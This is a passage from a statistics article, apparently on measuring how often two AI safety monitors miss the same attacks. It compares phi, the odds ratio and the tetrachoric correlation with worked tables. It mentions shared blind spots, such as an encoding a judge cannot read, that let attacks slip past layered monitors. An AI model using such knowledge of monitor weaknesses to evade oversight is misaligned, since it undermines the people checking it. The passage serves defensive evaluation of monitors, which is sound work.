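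Geenens (2023), in *Towards a universal representation of statistical dependence*, notes that any two miss rates and any positive odds ratio fit exactly one table. Phi, which unequal miss rates cap, lacks this freedom. But the freedom also means that one odds ratio can go with almost any number of joint misses. All the pairs below have an odds ratio of 9.3:

| Miss rates of A and B | Independence baseline | Joint miss rate | Phi |
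|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% and 1% | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.07 |
| 2% and 20% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.17 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.25% | 1.4% | 0.23 |
| 10% and 10% | 1% | 4% | 0.33 |
| 50% and 50% | 25% | 38% | 0.51 |

Pairs of monitors with the same miss rates can also have high Qs but very different numbers of joint misses. If A and B each missed 10% of 1,000 attacks but shared 80 misses instead of 40, the odds ratio would rise from 9.3 to 176. Q would rise only from 0.81 to 0.99, although twice as many attacks would get past both monitors. Phi, which increases linearly with the joint miss rate when the miss rates are fixed, would rise from 0.33 to 0.78. In the extreme case, an empty cell makes the odds ratio infinite or zero, however few attacks it is based on.

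### Pooling different kinds of attack

Test sets usually combine several kinds of attack, and the odds ratio behaves oddly when a tester pools them. Suppose there are two equal groups of 500 attacks, and A misses half of each. In the harder group, B misses 90% of the attacks that A misses and 50% of those that A catches. In the easier group, the figures are 50% and 10%. The counts are:

| | Both miss | Only A misses | Only B misses | Both catch | Odds ratio |
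|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harder group | 225 | 25 | 125 | 125 | 9 |
| Easier group | 125 | 125 | 25 | 225 | 9 |
| Pooled | 350 | 150 | 150 | 350 | 5.4 |

The odds ratio is 9 in both groups but 5.4 overall. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility, and it occurs because odds don't average the way probabilities do. In the pooled table, B misses 70% of the attacks that A misses, which is the average of the two groups' rates, 90% and 50%. The corresponding odds in the two groups, 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, average to 5 to 1, but a rate of 70% corresponds to odds of only 2.3 to 1.

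The difference between B's two miss rates is 40 percentage points in each group and in the pooled table. Phi falls slightly, from 0.44 to 0.40. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2016) shows that the groups' differences or ratios of rates can always be averaged into the overall figure with suitable weights. No such general weights exist for the odds ratio.

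The gap between the odds ratio within each group and the pooled odds ratio widens as the groups become less alike. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) illustrates this with a medical treatment, and the same happens with monitors. Suppose B's miss rates were 96.4% and 75% in the harder group and 25% and 3.6% in the easier one. The odds ratio would still be 9 in each group, but the pooled value would fall to 2.4.

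In these examples, attacks from either group are equally likely to beat A. *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2011) makes the general point that this kind of independence doesn't prevent the discrepancy. If A also missed more of the harder attacks, the harder group would supply many joint misses and the easier group many joint catches, which would raise the pooled odds ratio. Real test sets probably have both this effect and the one in the examples, which work in opposite directions.

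A tester therefore can't detect confounding just by splitting the attacks into types and seeing whether the odds ratio changes. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) notes that epidemiology students often learn this check, and gives an example in which two age groups each have an odds ratio of 1.537, but the odds ratio for the combined groups could be as low as 1.229. It describes real differences between the groups' odds ratios as a much more serious threat to the check, so a tester should look at each attack type separately before trusting any combined figure, including a weighted average such as the Mantel–Haenszel estimate.

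The pooled value of 5.4 still correctly describes the pooled table. With miss rates of 50%, the quadratic gives the correct joint miss rate of 35% for the pooled value, whereas it would give 37.5% for the groups' value of 9. A developer should use the pooled value to predict how many attacks from the same mix will get past both monitors. The separate values measure how strongly the monitors' misses are associated among attacks of one kind.

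### Moving a threshold

Developers also change miss rates by adjusting the monitors. Lowering A's threshold keeps the test set the same but moves attacks that scored just below the old threshold from A's misses to its catches. B may catch these attacks more or less often than the rest of A's misses. This is not random sampling within a row, so the odds ratio can change.

If A and B each went from missing 10% of attacks to missing 5%, the old odds ratio would predict a joint miss rate of 1.4%, and the old phi would predict 1.8%. Both predictions could be wrong. Geenens points out that the odds ratio stays constant at all thresholds only for one relationship between the underlying scores, which the statistician Robin Plackett described in 1965. Karl Pearson assumed instead that a pair of hidden normal variables lies behind every 2×2 table. *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient,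 and the Pearson-Yule Debate* (Ekström, 2011) recounts his dispute with Yule.

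## What does the tetrachoric correlation assume about the monitors?

Pearson proposed in 1900 that a yes-or-no record often comes from cutting a finer measurement at a threshold. Here, the finer measurement would be a hidden score for how harmless each attack looks to the monitor. The monitor misses the attack if this score is above its cut-off and catches it otherwise. Pearson also assumed that the two finer measurements follow a bivariate normal distribution. Each monitor's scores then follow a bell curve, and one number, the correlation, describes how closely the two monitors' scores move together. The tetrachoric correlation estimates that number from the 2×2 table.

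### From three rates to a correlation

Catches and misses reveal nothing about the units of the hidden scores, so we can give each score a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each monitor's miss rate then fixes its cut-off. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$, the cut-offs are

$$h_A = \Phi^{-1}(1-p_A), \qquad h_B = \Phi^{-1}(1-p_B)$$

Monitors A and B from the running example each miss 10% of attacks. In a standard normal distribution, 10% of values lie above 1.28, so both monitors have a cut-off of 1.28. A monitor that misses half of all attacks has a cut-off of 0, and one that misses 2% has a cut-off of 2.05.

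The joint miss rate is the share of attacks for which both scores are above their cut-offs. With $\varphi_2$ for the bivariate normal density and $r$ for the hidden correlation, this is

$$p_{AB} = \int_{h_A}^{\infty}\int_{h_B}^{\infty} \varphi_2(x,y;r)\,dy\,dx$$

The integral has no simple formula, so a program tries different values of $r$ until the result matches the observed joint miss rate. For two cut-offs of 1.28 it finds:

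| Hidden correlation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Joint miss rate | 1.0% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 3.9% | 4.7% | 10% |

The observed rate is 4%, which gives a tetrachoric correlation of about 0.61. The same calculation gives 0.72 for the two judges in Yang's study and −0.04 for the rule list and its judge.

Ekström proves that there is exactly one solution for every table. As $r$ goes from −1 to 1, the joint miss rate rises steadily from the lowest value the two miss rates allow to the highest. The tetrachoric correlation can therefore reach 1 at any miss rates. It is 1 for the pair with miss rates of 2% and 20% in which B misses everything that A misses, where phi was only 0.29. (Any table with an empty cell gives 1 or −1, which causes trouble when misses are rare.)

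The tetrachoric correlation does not depend on the monitors' miss rates. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) used it for this reason to compare language models' yes-or-no statements of confidence, since some models answer "yes" more often than others.

The tetrachoric correlation recovers the correlation between hidden scores when those scores are normal, as in a simulated example from the manual for Stata's *tetrachoric* command. The example draws 1,000 pairs of normal scores with a true correlation of 0.4, then splits each variable at a threshold so that about 85% of one and 15% of the other are coded 1. Phi for the resulting table is 0.13, while the tetrachoric estimate is 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08.

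The manual also gives a quick approximation that needs only the odds ratio:

$$r \approx \frac{\text{OR}^{\pi/4}-1}{\text{OR}^{\pi/4}+1}$$

For the running example, this approximation gives 0.70 instead of the exact 0.61. It is much closer when miss rates are near 50%, where an odds ratio of 9.3 corresponds to an exact value of 0.71. According to Stata, the approximation is poor for skewed variables. Records from good monitors are very skewed, so a tester should solve the integral instead.

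### What stays constant when thresholds move

If a developer changes a monitor's threshold without changing the monitor, the hidden scores stay the same and only the cut-off moves. Under Pearson's assumption, the tetrachoric correlation then stays constant, while phi and the odds ratio both change. All the pairs below have a hidden correlation of 0.61:

| Miss rate of each monitor | Joint miss rate | Phi | Odds ratio |
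|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.19 | 30 |
| 5% | 1.6% | 0.28 | 13 |
| 10% | 4% | 0.33 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 36% | 0.42 | 6.0 |

If A and B each went from missing 10% of attacks to missing 5%, a constant tetrachoric correlation would predict a joint miss rate of 1.6%, compared with 1.4% for a constant odds ratio and 1.8% for a constant phi. The predictions differ more, proportionally, as the thresholds move further. At miss rates of 1%, they are 0.20%, 0.08% and 0.34%, respectively. All three measures fit the original table perfectly, so the developer can't use that table to choose between the predictions.

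### Monitors with scores and monitors without

For a probe, the hidden score is the actual score that the developer compares with a threshold. For a judge that rates how suspicious a transcript is, it is that rating with the sign reversed. A judge that only answers yes or no fits less directly, but the probability it gives to "yes" can serve as the score. If the judge's answers vary from run to run, the hidden score includes that randomness, which lowers that score's correlation with other monitors' scores.

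Each monitor's scores don't have to follow a bell curve either. We can transform any continuous score into a normal one without changing the order of the attacks, and so without changing which ones the monitor misses. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) does this with the probabilities that language models give to correct answers. The tetrachoric correlation does make an assumption about how the two monitors' transformed scores depend on each other. Statisticians call this dependence, apart from each score's own distribution, a copula, and Pearson's assumption amounts to a Gaussian copula.

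The tetrachoric correlation's assumption of an underlying score with a threshold fits a list of forbidden text patterns badly. The list has no score that could show an attack nearly triggered it, and no threshold to adjust.

Blind spots can be a problem even for monitors that have scores. Suppose a judge can't read a certain encoding, so every attack written in it looks like harmless noise and gets missed. No reasonable threshold would change that. These attacks form a separate clump of scores well above the cut-off, while other attacks may follow the normal model quite well. *Robust Estimation of Polyserial Correlation Coefficients* calls this partial misspecification, meaning that the model is wrong for only part of the data.

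*On the correlation of a naturally and an artificially dichotomized variable* (Ulrich and Wirtz, 2004) covers pairs in which only one variable has a hidden score, such as the judge in a pairing of a rule list and a judge. The usual advice in psychology is to use phi for two naturally either-or variables and the tetrachoric correlation for two made by splitting hidden scores at a threshold, but neither suits the mixed case. Ulrich and Wirtz assume that the hidden score is normally distributed within each of the two groups defined by the natural variable, with the same spread but different averages.

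To apply this to the running example, suppose that A is a rule list. B misses 40% of the attacks that A misses and 6.7% of those that A catches. On B's hidden scale, those rates put the averages of the two groups 1.25 standard deviations apart:

$$D = \Phi^{-1}(0.4) - \Phi^{-1}(0.067) = -0.25 + 1.50 = 1.25$$

The correlation between A's record and B's hidden score is then

$$\frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2 + \dfrac{1}{p_A(1-p_A)}}} = \frac{1.25}{\sqrt{1.56 + 11.1}} = 0.35$$

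This is much lower than the tetrachoric value of 0.61 from the same table, because A's side of the correlation is now a plain 0 or 1. The assumptions also conflict with the tetrachoric model, which requires B's scores as a whole to be normal. They can't be, because two bell curves with different averages don't add up to a single bell curve. A tester with a panel of rule lists, judges and probes therefore has to choose between treating every monitor as if it had a hidden score and using coefficients that mean different things for different pairs of monitors.

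### Pearson against Yule

Pearson and his former student Yule quarrelled over whether it makes sense to look for a continuum behind a yes-or-no record. In one of Pearson's main examples, a table of 2,081 smallpox patients from an 1893 epidemic, phi between vaccination and recovery is 0.3 and the tetrachoric correlation is 0.6. Yule objected in 1912 that the unvaccinated are all equally unvaccinated and that "all those who have died of small-pox are all equally dead". In his view, a correlation between imaginary continuous variables was not the correlation between the two attributes.

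Pearson and his colleague Heron replied in 1913 with almost 200 pages. They argued that death and recovery are a coarse measure of how severe the illness was, and asked, "Does Mr Yule look upon death as the addition of one unit to recovery?" They argued that immunity from vaccination also comes in degrees, and accused Yule of inventing easy methods with no reasoned theory behind them.

Phi treats the two outcomes as numbers. Ekström shows that the choice of numbers can change only phi's sign, but phi still requires the outcomes to have an order. This requirement is much weaker than joint normality, and catches and misses clearly meet it.

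Yule and Pearson would each have a good case with monitors. An attack that gets through does the same harm whether the monitor missed it narrowly or by a wide margin, which favours Yule if the question is about a system with fixed thresholds. But the developer chose those thresholds and may change them. Someone who wants to know how alike the monitors are, regardless of their current thresholds, is asking about their scores, as Pearson would have said. Pearson's case is also stronger for a probe than it was for death from smallpox, because a probe produces an actual score that a tester can look at.

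Ekström tries to reconcile the two sides by proving that, for fixed miss rates, each phi corresponds to exactly one tetrachoric correlation and the two rise together. They always have the same sign, and both are zero exactly when the misses are independent. Ekström concludes that the choice between them is "in principle a matter of preference only".

This holds for a single pair at fixed thresholds, but it is less useful for comparing several pairs, because the correspondence changes with the miss rates. The earlier pair, in which each monitor misses half of all attacks and both miss a third, has the same phi as the running example (0.33) but a tetrachoric correlation of 0.50 instead of 0.61. The two measures can even rank pairs in opposite orders. The pair with miss rates of 2% and 20% has a lower phi than the running example but a higher tetrachoric correlation (1 against 0.61).

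Ekström plays down such differences, arguing that values between 0 and 1 have no particular meaning. That seems wrong when a developer uses the coefficient to predict joint misses at new thresholds, because 0.50 and 0.61 lead to different predictions.

### Why one table can't test the assumption

The four cells of a 2×2 table add up to 100%, so the two miss rates and the joint miss rate determine the whole table. The threshold model also has three parameters, two cut-offs and a correlation, so it can reproduce any table exactly (if we allow correlations of −1 and 1). A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the hidden scores are normally distributed.

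Cheng, Yang and Hsu (2025), in *Identifiability of Polychoric Models with Latent Elliptical Distributions*, prove that the cut-offs and the correlation are also uniquely determined if the hidden scores follow some other distributions, such as a logistic distribution or a t distribution (which has heavier tails than a normal one) with a given number of degrees of freedom. So the data determine one correlation for each assumed distribution, but a 2×2 table gives no reason to prefer one distribution to another.

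The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose that A and B share an all-or-nothing blind spot, which contains a share $s$ of the attacks, and that they miss the other attacks independently, each with probability $q$. To match the running example we need

$$s + (1-s)\,q = 0.10, \qquad s + (1-s)\,q^2 = 0.04$$

The solution is $s = 3.6\%$ and $q = 6.7\%$. These values give exactly the same table as two normal scores with a correlation of 0.61. If the developer then tightens both thresholds until each monitor misses 5% of attacks, only misses outside the blind spot are reduced. The joint miss rate falls to 3.6%, whereas the normal model predicts 1.6%. Further tightening would barely reduce joint misses, because nearly all the remaining ones are in the blind spot.

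Grønneberg, Moss and Foldnes (2020), in *Partial Identification of Latent Correlations with Binary Data*, show just how little a single table says about the hidden correlation. They prove that any table without empty cells is compatible with every correlation strictly between −1 and 1. Their construction puts both cut-offs at 0 and gives the attacks only four possible pairs of scores:

| Attacks | A's hidden score | B's hidden score |
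|---|---:|---:|
| Both miss | $a$ | $a$ |
| Only A misses | $b$ | $-b$ |
| Only B misses | $-b$ | $b$ |
| Both catch | $-a$ | $-a$ |

Any positive $a$ and $b$ reproduce the catches and misses. For the running example, the correlation between the scores works out as

$$\frac{2a^2 - b^2}{2a^2 + b^2}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, this is one third, the same value as phi. If $a$ is ten times $b$, it is 0.99, and if $b$ is ten times $a$, it is −0.96.

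No real monitor has scores like these, but assuming more realistic scores doesn't narrow the range of possible correlations much. Grønneberg and colleagues also calculated this range for scores that are each normally distributed on their own but whose dependence on each other is unknown. With both cut-offs at 1.2, close to the 1.28 of the running example, the range covers nearly everything from −1 to 1.

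Testers can check the assumption if they record more than catches and misses. If each monitor's answers have three ordered levels, such as pass, review and block, the table for two monitors has nine cells and eight free proportions. The normal model has only five parameters (two cut-offs per monitor and the correlation), so it can fail to fit the data. A good fit still wouldn't prove the assumption. In *Partial Identification of Latent Correlations with Ordinal Data*, Moss and Grønneberg (2023) examined scores with a true correlation of 0.7 without assuming a particular form of dependence. Even with ten levels per variable, the range of possible correlations was too wide to be informative.

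Keeping the monitors' scores, where they exist, is better because the tester can then compute the tetrachoric correlation at several thresholds. Under a Gaussian copula, these correlations should agree apart from sampling error. If the correlation rises as the thresholds get stricter, the normal model will underestimate joint misses at strict thresholds.

### A Gaussian copula for language models' errors

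Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, applied the threshold model to groups of language models to find which ones to combine when a developer can afford to query only a few. They gave each model a hidden, normally distributed score and a cut-off set by its error rate, and estimated a tetrachoric correlation for every pair. The models judged 8,366 statements about medicine and 10,000 about general academic subjects as true or false, and classified 10,000 film reviews as positive or negative. They answered in one word, without writing out their reasoning.

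The tetrachoric correlations averaged 0.55 for 12 models on the medical statements. They were about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 across families. On the film reviews, where the models were right 91% to 96% of the time, the average was 0.90. Phi would have been hard to compare across these tasks because the models' error rates differed so much. But the tetrachoric comparison assumes that the normal model is about right for both tasks.

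Turkmen and colleagues then generated artificial errors from the fitted model and compared them with the real ones. The joint error rates of the 66 medical pairs matched closely, but this was bound to happen, since the researchers had chosen each correlation to reproduce the pair's joint error rate. A more useful check compared the number of models that were wrong on the same statement, which the researchers hadn't used to fit the model. The artificial and real distributions were again close in all three datasets. This is evidence that a Gaussian copula can describe errors across a group of models, but it is limited, because the researchers judged the fit from charts, using the same data to which they had fitted the model. A chart dominated by statements that every model got right may also hide a poor fit in the rare cases where nearly all of them failed, which matter most for monitors.

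They also proved that adding more models can't remove all errors. If all the models have accuracy $\alpha$ and every pair has the same positive correlation $\rho$, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

With the medical test's average accuracy of 74.6% and average correlation of 0.55, an endless supply of such models would only reduce the error rate from about 25% to about 19%. This limit doesn't apply to monitors when one flag is enough to stop an attack. Under the same Gaussian copula, every monitor has some chance of catching any given attack, so the share that gets past all of them would keep falling towards zero as the developer added monitors. The share would level off above zero if some attacks were certain to get past every monitor, but a Gaussian copula with correlations below 1 can't represent such attacks.

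With five models, the study's selection method had a 16.3% error rate on the medical statements, compared with 17.0% for taking the five most accurate. This small gain doesn't support the copula, because the method counted patterns of answers directly and never used the fitted correlations.

The study also makes assumptions that someone testing monitors shouldn't. It pools errors on true and false statements when fitting the copula, which for monitors would mean mixing misses with false alarms. Half the statements were true by design. The formula for the limit assumes equal correlations, although the study found higher ones within families.

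### When the correlations contradict each other

Turkmen and colleagues had to allow for one more problem, which arises with three or more monitors. A program computes each tetrachoric correlation from its own 2×2 table, without regard to the others, and the results may be impossible to combine. If A's scores are very similar to B's and also to C's, then B's and C's can't be unrelated. In general, the third correlation must satisfy

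$$r_{BC} \;\ge\; r_{AB}\,r_{AC} - \sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{AC}^2)}$$

and there is a matching upper limit with a plus sign. A table of correlations that meets all such conditions is positive semidefinite, which means that no weighted sum of the scores has a negative variance. Real scores always meet this requirement, but separately estimated correlations may not.

Suppose monitors A, B and C each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks. A shares 60 of its misses with B and 60 with C, while B and C share 20. These counts are possible, and they give tetrachoric correlations of 0.83 for A and B, 0.83 for A and C, and 0.26 for B and C. But if the three monitors' scores were jointly normal, the first two correlations would require the third to be at least 0.38. The normal model therefore fits each pair perfectly but cannot fit all three pairs at once.

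Phi never has this problem when the tester computes it from one complete set of attacks, because it is then the ordinary correlation between actual columns of numbers.

An inconsistent table may be a sign that the hidden scores aren't jointly normal, but it can also come from having too few attacks. In an example from Stata's manual with eight yes-or-no survey questions, the correlations from 3,221 people were consistent, but those from 18 people had two negative eigenvalues (a consistent, or positive semidefinite, table has none). A table can also be inconsistent because some monitors failed to run on some attacks, so each pair's correlation was computed from a different subset.

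A tester needs a consistent table before simulating a panel or fitting many factor models, and software can replace an inconsistent table with a nearby consistent one. Turkmen and colleagues did this by raising any negative eigenvalues to a small positive number and rescaling the result. In Stata's example with 18 people, the repair changed at least one correlation by 0.23. A change that large could make a moderately related pair of monitors look nearly unrelated, so a tester who repairs a table should report the largest change along with the result.

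## Which measure holds up when misses are rare?

Good monitors miss few attacks, and low miss rates are where the three measures disagree most. To see this, compare the running example, pair X, with pair Y, whose monitors each miss 100 of 10,000 attacks and jointly miss 20:

| | Pair X | Pair Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Miss rate of each monitor | 10% | 1% |
| Joint miss rate | 4% | 0.2% |
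| B's miss rate where A misses | 40% | 20% |
| B's miss rate where A catches | 6.7% | 0.8% |
| **Phi** | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| **Odds ratio** | 9.3 | 31 |
| **Tetrachoric correlation** | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Pair X is clearly more dependent than pair Y when measured by phi, but less dependent when measured by the odds ratio. The two pairs are about equally dependent when measured by the tetrachoric correlation.

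Phi and the odds ratio disagree because they differ in how they compare B's miss rate on attacks A misses with its miss rate on attacks A catches. When A and B have equal overall miss rates, phi is the difference between these two rates, which is 33 percentage points for X and 19 for Y. The odds ratio is closer to their quotient, which is 6 for X and 25 for Y. Both comparisons are accurate. B stops 60% of the attacks that get past A in pair X and 80% in pair Y, but its miss rate on those attacks is 4 times its overall miss rate in X and 20 times in Y.

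### Three meanings of "insensitive to base rates"

Suppose the developer improves both of X's monitors until each misses 1% of attacks instead of 10%. The first three rows of the table show the joint miss rates predicted earlier, each of which assumes that one measure stays constant, along with the resulting values of the other two measures. In the last row, the monitors stay as they were, but the tester adds 9,000 easy attacks that both catch.

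| How the miss rates fall to 1% | Joint miss rate | Phi | Tetrachoric correlation | Odds ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi stays constant | 0.34% | 0.33 | 0.77 | 77 |
| Tetrachoric correlation stays constant | 0.20% | 0.19 | 0.61 | 30 |
| Odds ratio stays constant | 0.08% | 0.07 | 0.38 | 9.3 |
| Tester adds easy attacks | 0.40% | 0.39 | 0.82 | 109 |

Adding easy attacks raises the odds ratio almost twelvefold and also changes the tetrachoric correlation, although textbooks often describe both as insensitive to base rates. The odds ratio is insensitive only to re-weighting rows or columns, and the tetrachoric correlation only to moving thresholds on jointly normal scores. Phi changes less than either when easy attacks are added, though it is not known for being insensitive to base rates. The share of A's misses that B also misses stays at 40%.

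The choice of measure matters more as monitors improve. If each of X's monitors missed only 0.1% of attacks, B would still miss a third of the attacks A misses under a constant phi. It would miss about a tenth of them under a constant tetrachoric correlation and less than 1% under a constant odds ratio. When the monitors have equal miss rates and phi is positive and constant, this share can never fall below phi. Under a constant odds ratio, it shrinks roughly in proportion to the miss rate. So a developer who expects phi to stay the same for better monitors is in effect assuming that a core of attacks will keep getting past both, while expecting a constant odds ratio amounts to assuming that better monitors will hardly ever miss the same attack.

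Retesting the improved monitors would show which of the three assumptions is right, but only with a lot of attacks. In a test of 1,000 attacks, the assumptions predict about 3, 2 and 1 joint misses, which are too close to tell apart, but in a test of 10,000 they predict 34, 20 and 8.

### Base rates in 60,415 prison assessments

Babchishin and Helmus (2015), in *The influence of base rates on correlations*, examined how much base rates affect correlations in real data. Canadian correctional staff had assessed 60,415 offenders on 109 yes-or-no items about their criminal history and the harm they had caused, and rated each offender's overall risk as low, moderate or high. Each item's base rate is the share of offenders it applied to, and these ranged from 0.2% to 99.7%.

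Babchishin and Helmus measured the association between each item and the overall rating in six ways. They then correlated the size of the association with the item's distance from a 50% base rate. A strongly negative figure means that the measure shrinks for very rare and very common items:

| Measure of association | Correlation with distance from a 50% base rate |
|---|---:|
| Pearson correlation | −0.81 |
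| Kendall's tau (a rank correlation) | −0.80 |
| Polychoric correlation | −0.49 |
| Cohen's d (difference between group averages, in standard deviations) | −0.30 |
| Pearson correlation adjusted to a common base rate | −0.28 |
| AUC | −0.19 |

The polychoric correlation extends the tetrachoric correlation to variables with more than two ordered levels. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen offender to whom the item applies has a higher risk rating than one to whom it doesn't, with ties counting half.

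The Pearson correlation was generally below about 0.20 for items with base rates below 10% or above 90%. For example, only 0.6% of the offenders had a previous offence against a disabled or infirm victim. This item's Pearson correlation with the risk rating was 0.06, which most researchers would dismiss as trivial, but its polychoric correlation was 0.39 and its AUC was 0.72. By comparison, half of the offenders had a previous violent offence, and that item had a Pearson correlation of 0.40, a polychoric correlation of 0.55 and an AUC of 0.71.

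This is good evidence that ordinary correlations, including phi, shrink when an event is rare, but weaker evidence about which alternative is best. The base rates differed because the items differed, not because anyone moved a threshold. Babchishin and Helmus point out that staff may have been unsure how to interpret unusual items and given them less weight, in which case even a good measure should shrink a little. The study also didn't test the odds ratio, which it recommends for pairs of yes-or-no variables, and its risk rating had three levels, while a monitor's record has two.

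The AUC's good result suggests that testers who have scores from one monitor, B, can usefully calculate how often B scores a random attack that A missed as less suspicious than a random attack that A caught. This measure doesn't depend on B's threshold, but it still depends on A's.

McGrath and Meyer (2006), in *When Effect Sizes Disagree*, question whether insensitivity to base rates is always an advantage. They quote a textbook's example in which smoking and lung cancer have a correlation of only about 0.10, although smokers have about 11 times the risk. The correlation is low because most smokers never get lung cancer, so smoking is a poor predictor of who will. In pair Y, a miss by A is also a poor predictor of a miss by B, because B catches four out of five of the attacks A misses. A developer who wants to know how often B will fail as a backup has reason to prefer a measure that reflects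 this. A developer looking for a common cause has more reason to use the odds ratio, just as an elevenfold risk matters to epidemiologists looking for the causes of cancer.

McGrath and Meyer add that a measure sensitive to base rates, when computed on a sample, applies to a population only if both have the same base rates. Red-teamers often build test sets from attacks that are unusually hard to catch, so phi from such a set may be a poor estimate of phi for easier attacks. They also note that rare events reduce statistical power, the chance of detecting a real association. By their formula, splitting a sample 95 to 5 instead of evenly reduces power by 81%. An odds ratio does not show this loss unless the tester reports a confidence interval with it.

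### How many joint misses are enough?

The usual interval for an odds ratio starts from its natural logarithm, whose standard error depends on the four cell counts:

$$\text{SE}(\ln \text{OR}) = \sqrt{\frac1a+\frac1b+\frac1c+\frac1d}$$

For pair X, the standard error of the log odds ratio is $\sqrt{1/40 + 1/60 + 1/60 + 1/840}$, or 0.244. The log odds ratio is 2.23, so its 95% interval is 2.23 ± 1.96 × 0.244, which gives an odds ratio between 5.8 and 15. With only 100 attacks in the same proportions, the cells would be 4, 6, 6 and 84, and the interval for the odds ratio would run from about 2 to 42. That would suggest some dependence, but the interval is too wide to show whether it is slight or severe.

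The smallest cells dominate the formula, and for good monitors the smallest is usually the joint misses. Pair Y has ten times as many attacks as pair X but half as many joint misses, and its log odds ratio is less precise. These are the 95% intervals for both pairs, using large-sample formulas:

| | Pair X | Pair Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phi | 0.24 to 0.43 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Odds ratio | 5.8 to 15 | 18 to 53 |
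| Tetrachoric correlation | 0.50 to 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.72 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the opposite rankings. The difference in phi is 2.3 times its standard error, and the difference in the log odds ratio is 3.2 times its standard error in the other direction. Collecting more attacks would only strengthen the evidence for both rankings.

To estimate the odds ratio to within a factor of two either way, a tester needs about 480 attacks for a pair like X and about 6,000 for a pair like Y. If both monitors missed only 0.1% of attacks and the tetrachoric correlation stayed at 0.61, the tester would need nearly 100,000.

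The same formula gives intervals for the odds ratios in Yang's comparison. The two judges' odds ratio of about 15 has an interval from 8.1 to 28. For the rule list and the judge paired with it, the interval runs from 0.37 to 2.0. The two judges' misses are clearly more dependent, but the other pair has just seven joint misses, so its odds ratio could still be nearly 2.

Agresti (1999), in *On Logit Confidence Intervals for the Odds Ratio with Small Samples*, calculated how often a nominal 95% logit interval contains the true odds ratio. With ten observations in each of two groups and true odds ratios below 20, it did so at least 94.9% of the time, although many textbooks warn that the interval is too narrow in small samples. The result was this good partly because Agresti let the interval cover every possible value whenever a cell was empty, which guaranteed that it contained the true value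 but made it uninformative.

### When no attack beats both monitors

Suppose two monitors each miss 10 of 1,000 attacks and never the same one. Independent monitors with these miss rates would share only 0.1 misses on average, so we should expect to see no shared misses from them. Yet the odds ratio is 0 and the tetrachoric correlation is −1, which looks like perfect complementarity, while phi is −0.01.

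A test with no joint misses is also quite likely for monitors that do fail together. If each has a true miss rate of 1% and their odds ratio is 9.3, about 45% of tests with 1,000 attacks will contain no joint misses. If their tetrachoric correlation is 0.61 instead, about 14% will. Cornfield's exact method, which Agresti uses for comparison, gives a 95% interval for the odds ratio from 0 to about 50. The data are therefore compatible with anything from perfect complementarity to stronger dependence than in pair Y.

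Statisticians often add one half to each of the four cells so that the odds ratio is never zero or infinite. *CFA with binary variables in small samples* notes that this minimises the bias of the log odds ratio. But bias is an average over many tests, and the estimate from a single test can still be misleading. Here the cells become 0.5, 10.5, 10.5 and 980.5, and the odds ratio rises from 0 to 4.4. Two monitors that never failed together now appear to be positively dependent, because the half added to the joint-miss cell is five times the number of joint misses expected by chance.

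The tetrachoric correlation is even less stable. Stata has an option that raises the empty cell to one half while keeping the row and column totals. With this option, the correlation for the same two monitors goes from −1 to about 0.28. The psych package for the statistics language R makes a similar correction by default. Its manual page, R Documentation's *Tetrachoric, polychoric, biserial and polyserial correlations from various types of input*, lists several tables on which another program, Mplus, gave surprising results. In three of them, no case has both characteristics:

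| Neither characteristic | Only one | Only the other | Both | Both, expected by chance | Correlation reported by Mplus |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 44,268 | 193 | 14 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 24,875 | 265 | 47 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 62,503 | 105 | 768 | 0 | 1.27 | −0.10 |

The sign of the correlation in the sixth column depends on the number of cases expected by chance, shown in the fifth. The correlation is positive where that number is less than half, zero where it is almost exactly half, and negative where it is more. Replacing zero with one half would produce this pattern, so the sign comes from the correction and the margins.

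Different software can therefore give different tetrachoric correlations for the same data. *Different results on tetrachorical correlations in Mplus and Stata* (2006) compared the two programs on psychiatric data from 3,021 people. Mplus often gave considerably smaller correlations, and the results differed most where cells were empty or nearly empty. Stata's developer responded by announcing a modified procedure. A tester who reports a tetrachoric correlation should name the software and the correction, and should mark every pair with an empty cell.

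The tetrachoric correlation can still be useful for skewed records. In *A Monte Carlo Evaluation of the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient*, Greer, Dunlap and Beatty (2003) found in simulations that it performed well even with extreme proportions, provided that no cell was empty. They also found that adding one half reduced its bias and standard error on average. It is a reasonable choice for Pair Y, which has 20 joint misses, but not for a pair with one joint miss or none, and a panel of good monitors may contain many such pairs.

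The opposite kind of empty cell occurs when one monitor misses every attack that the other misses, as in the earlier pair with miss rates of 2% and 20%. Adding one half to each cell changes that pair's odds ratio from infinity to 182, with an interval from 11 to about 3,000. Agresti objects to the upper limit because the data are consistent with an infinite odds ratio, and recommends giving the interval no upper limit. He also recommends adding fractions in proportion to the row and column totals, which moves the table towards independence instead of towards four equal cells. This suits monitors better, because four equal cells would mean that each monitor misses half of all attacks.

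### Exact bounds on the joint miss rate

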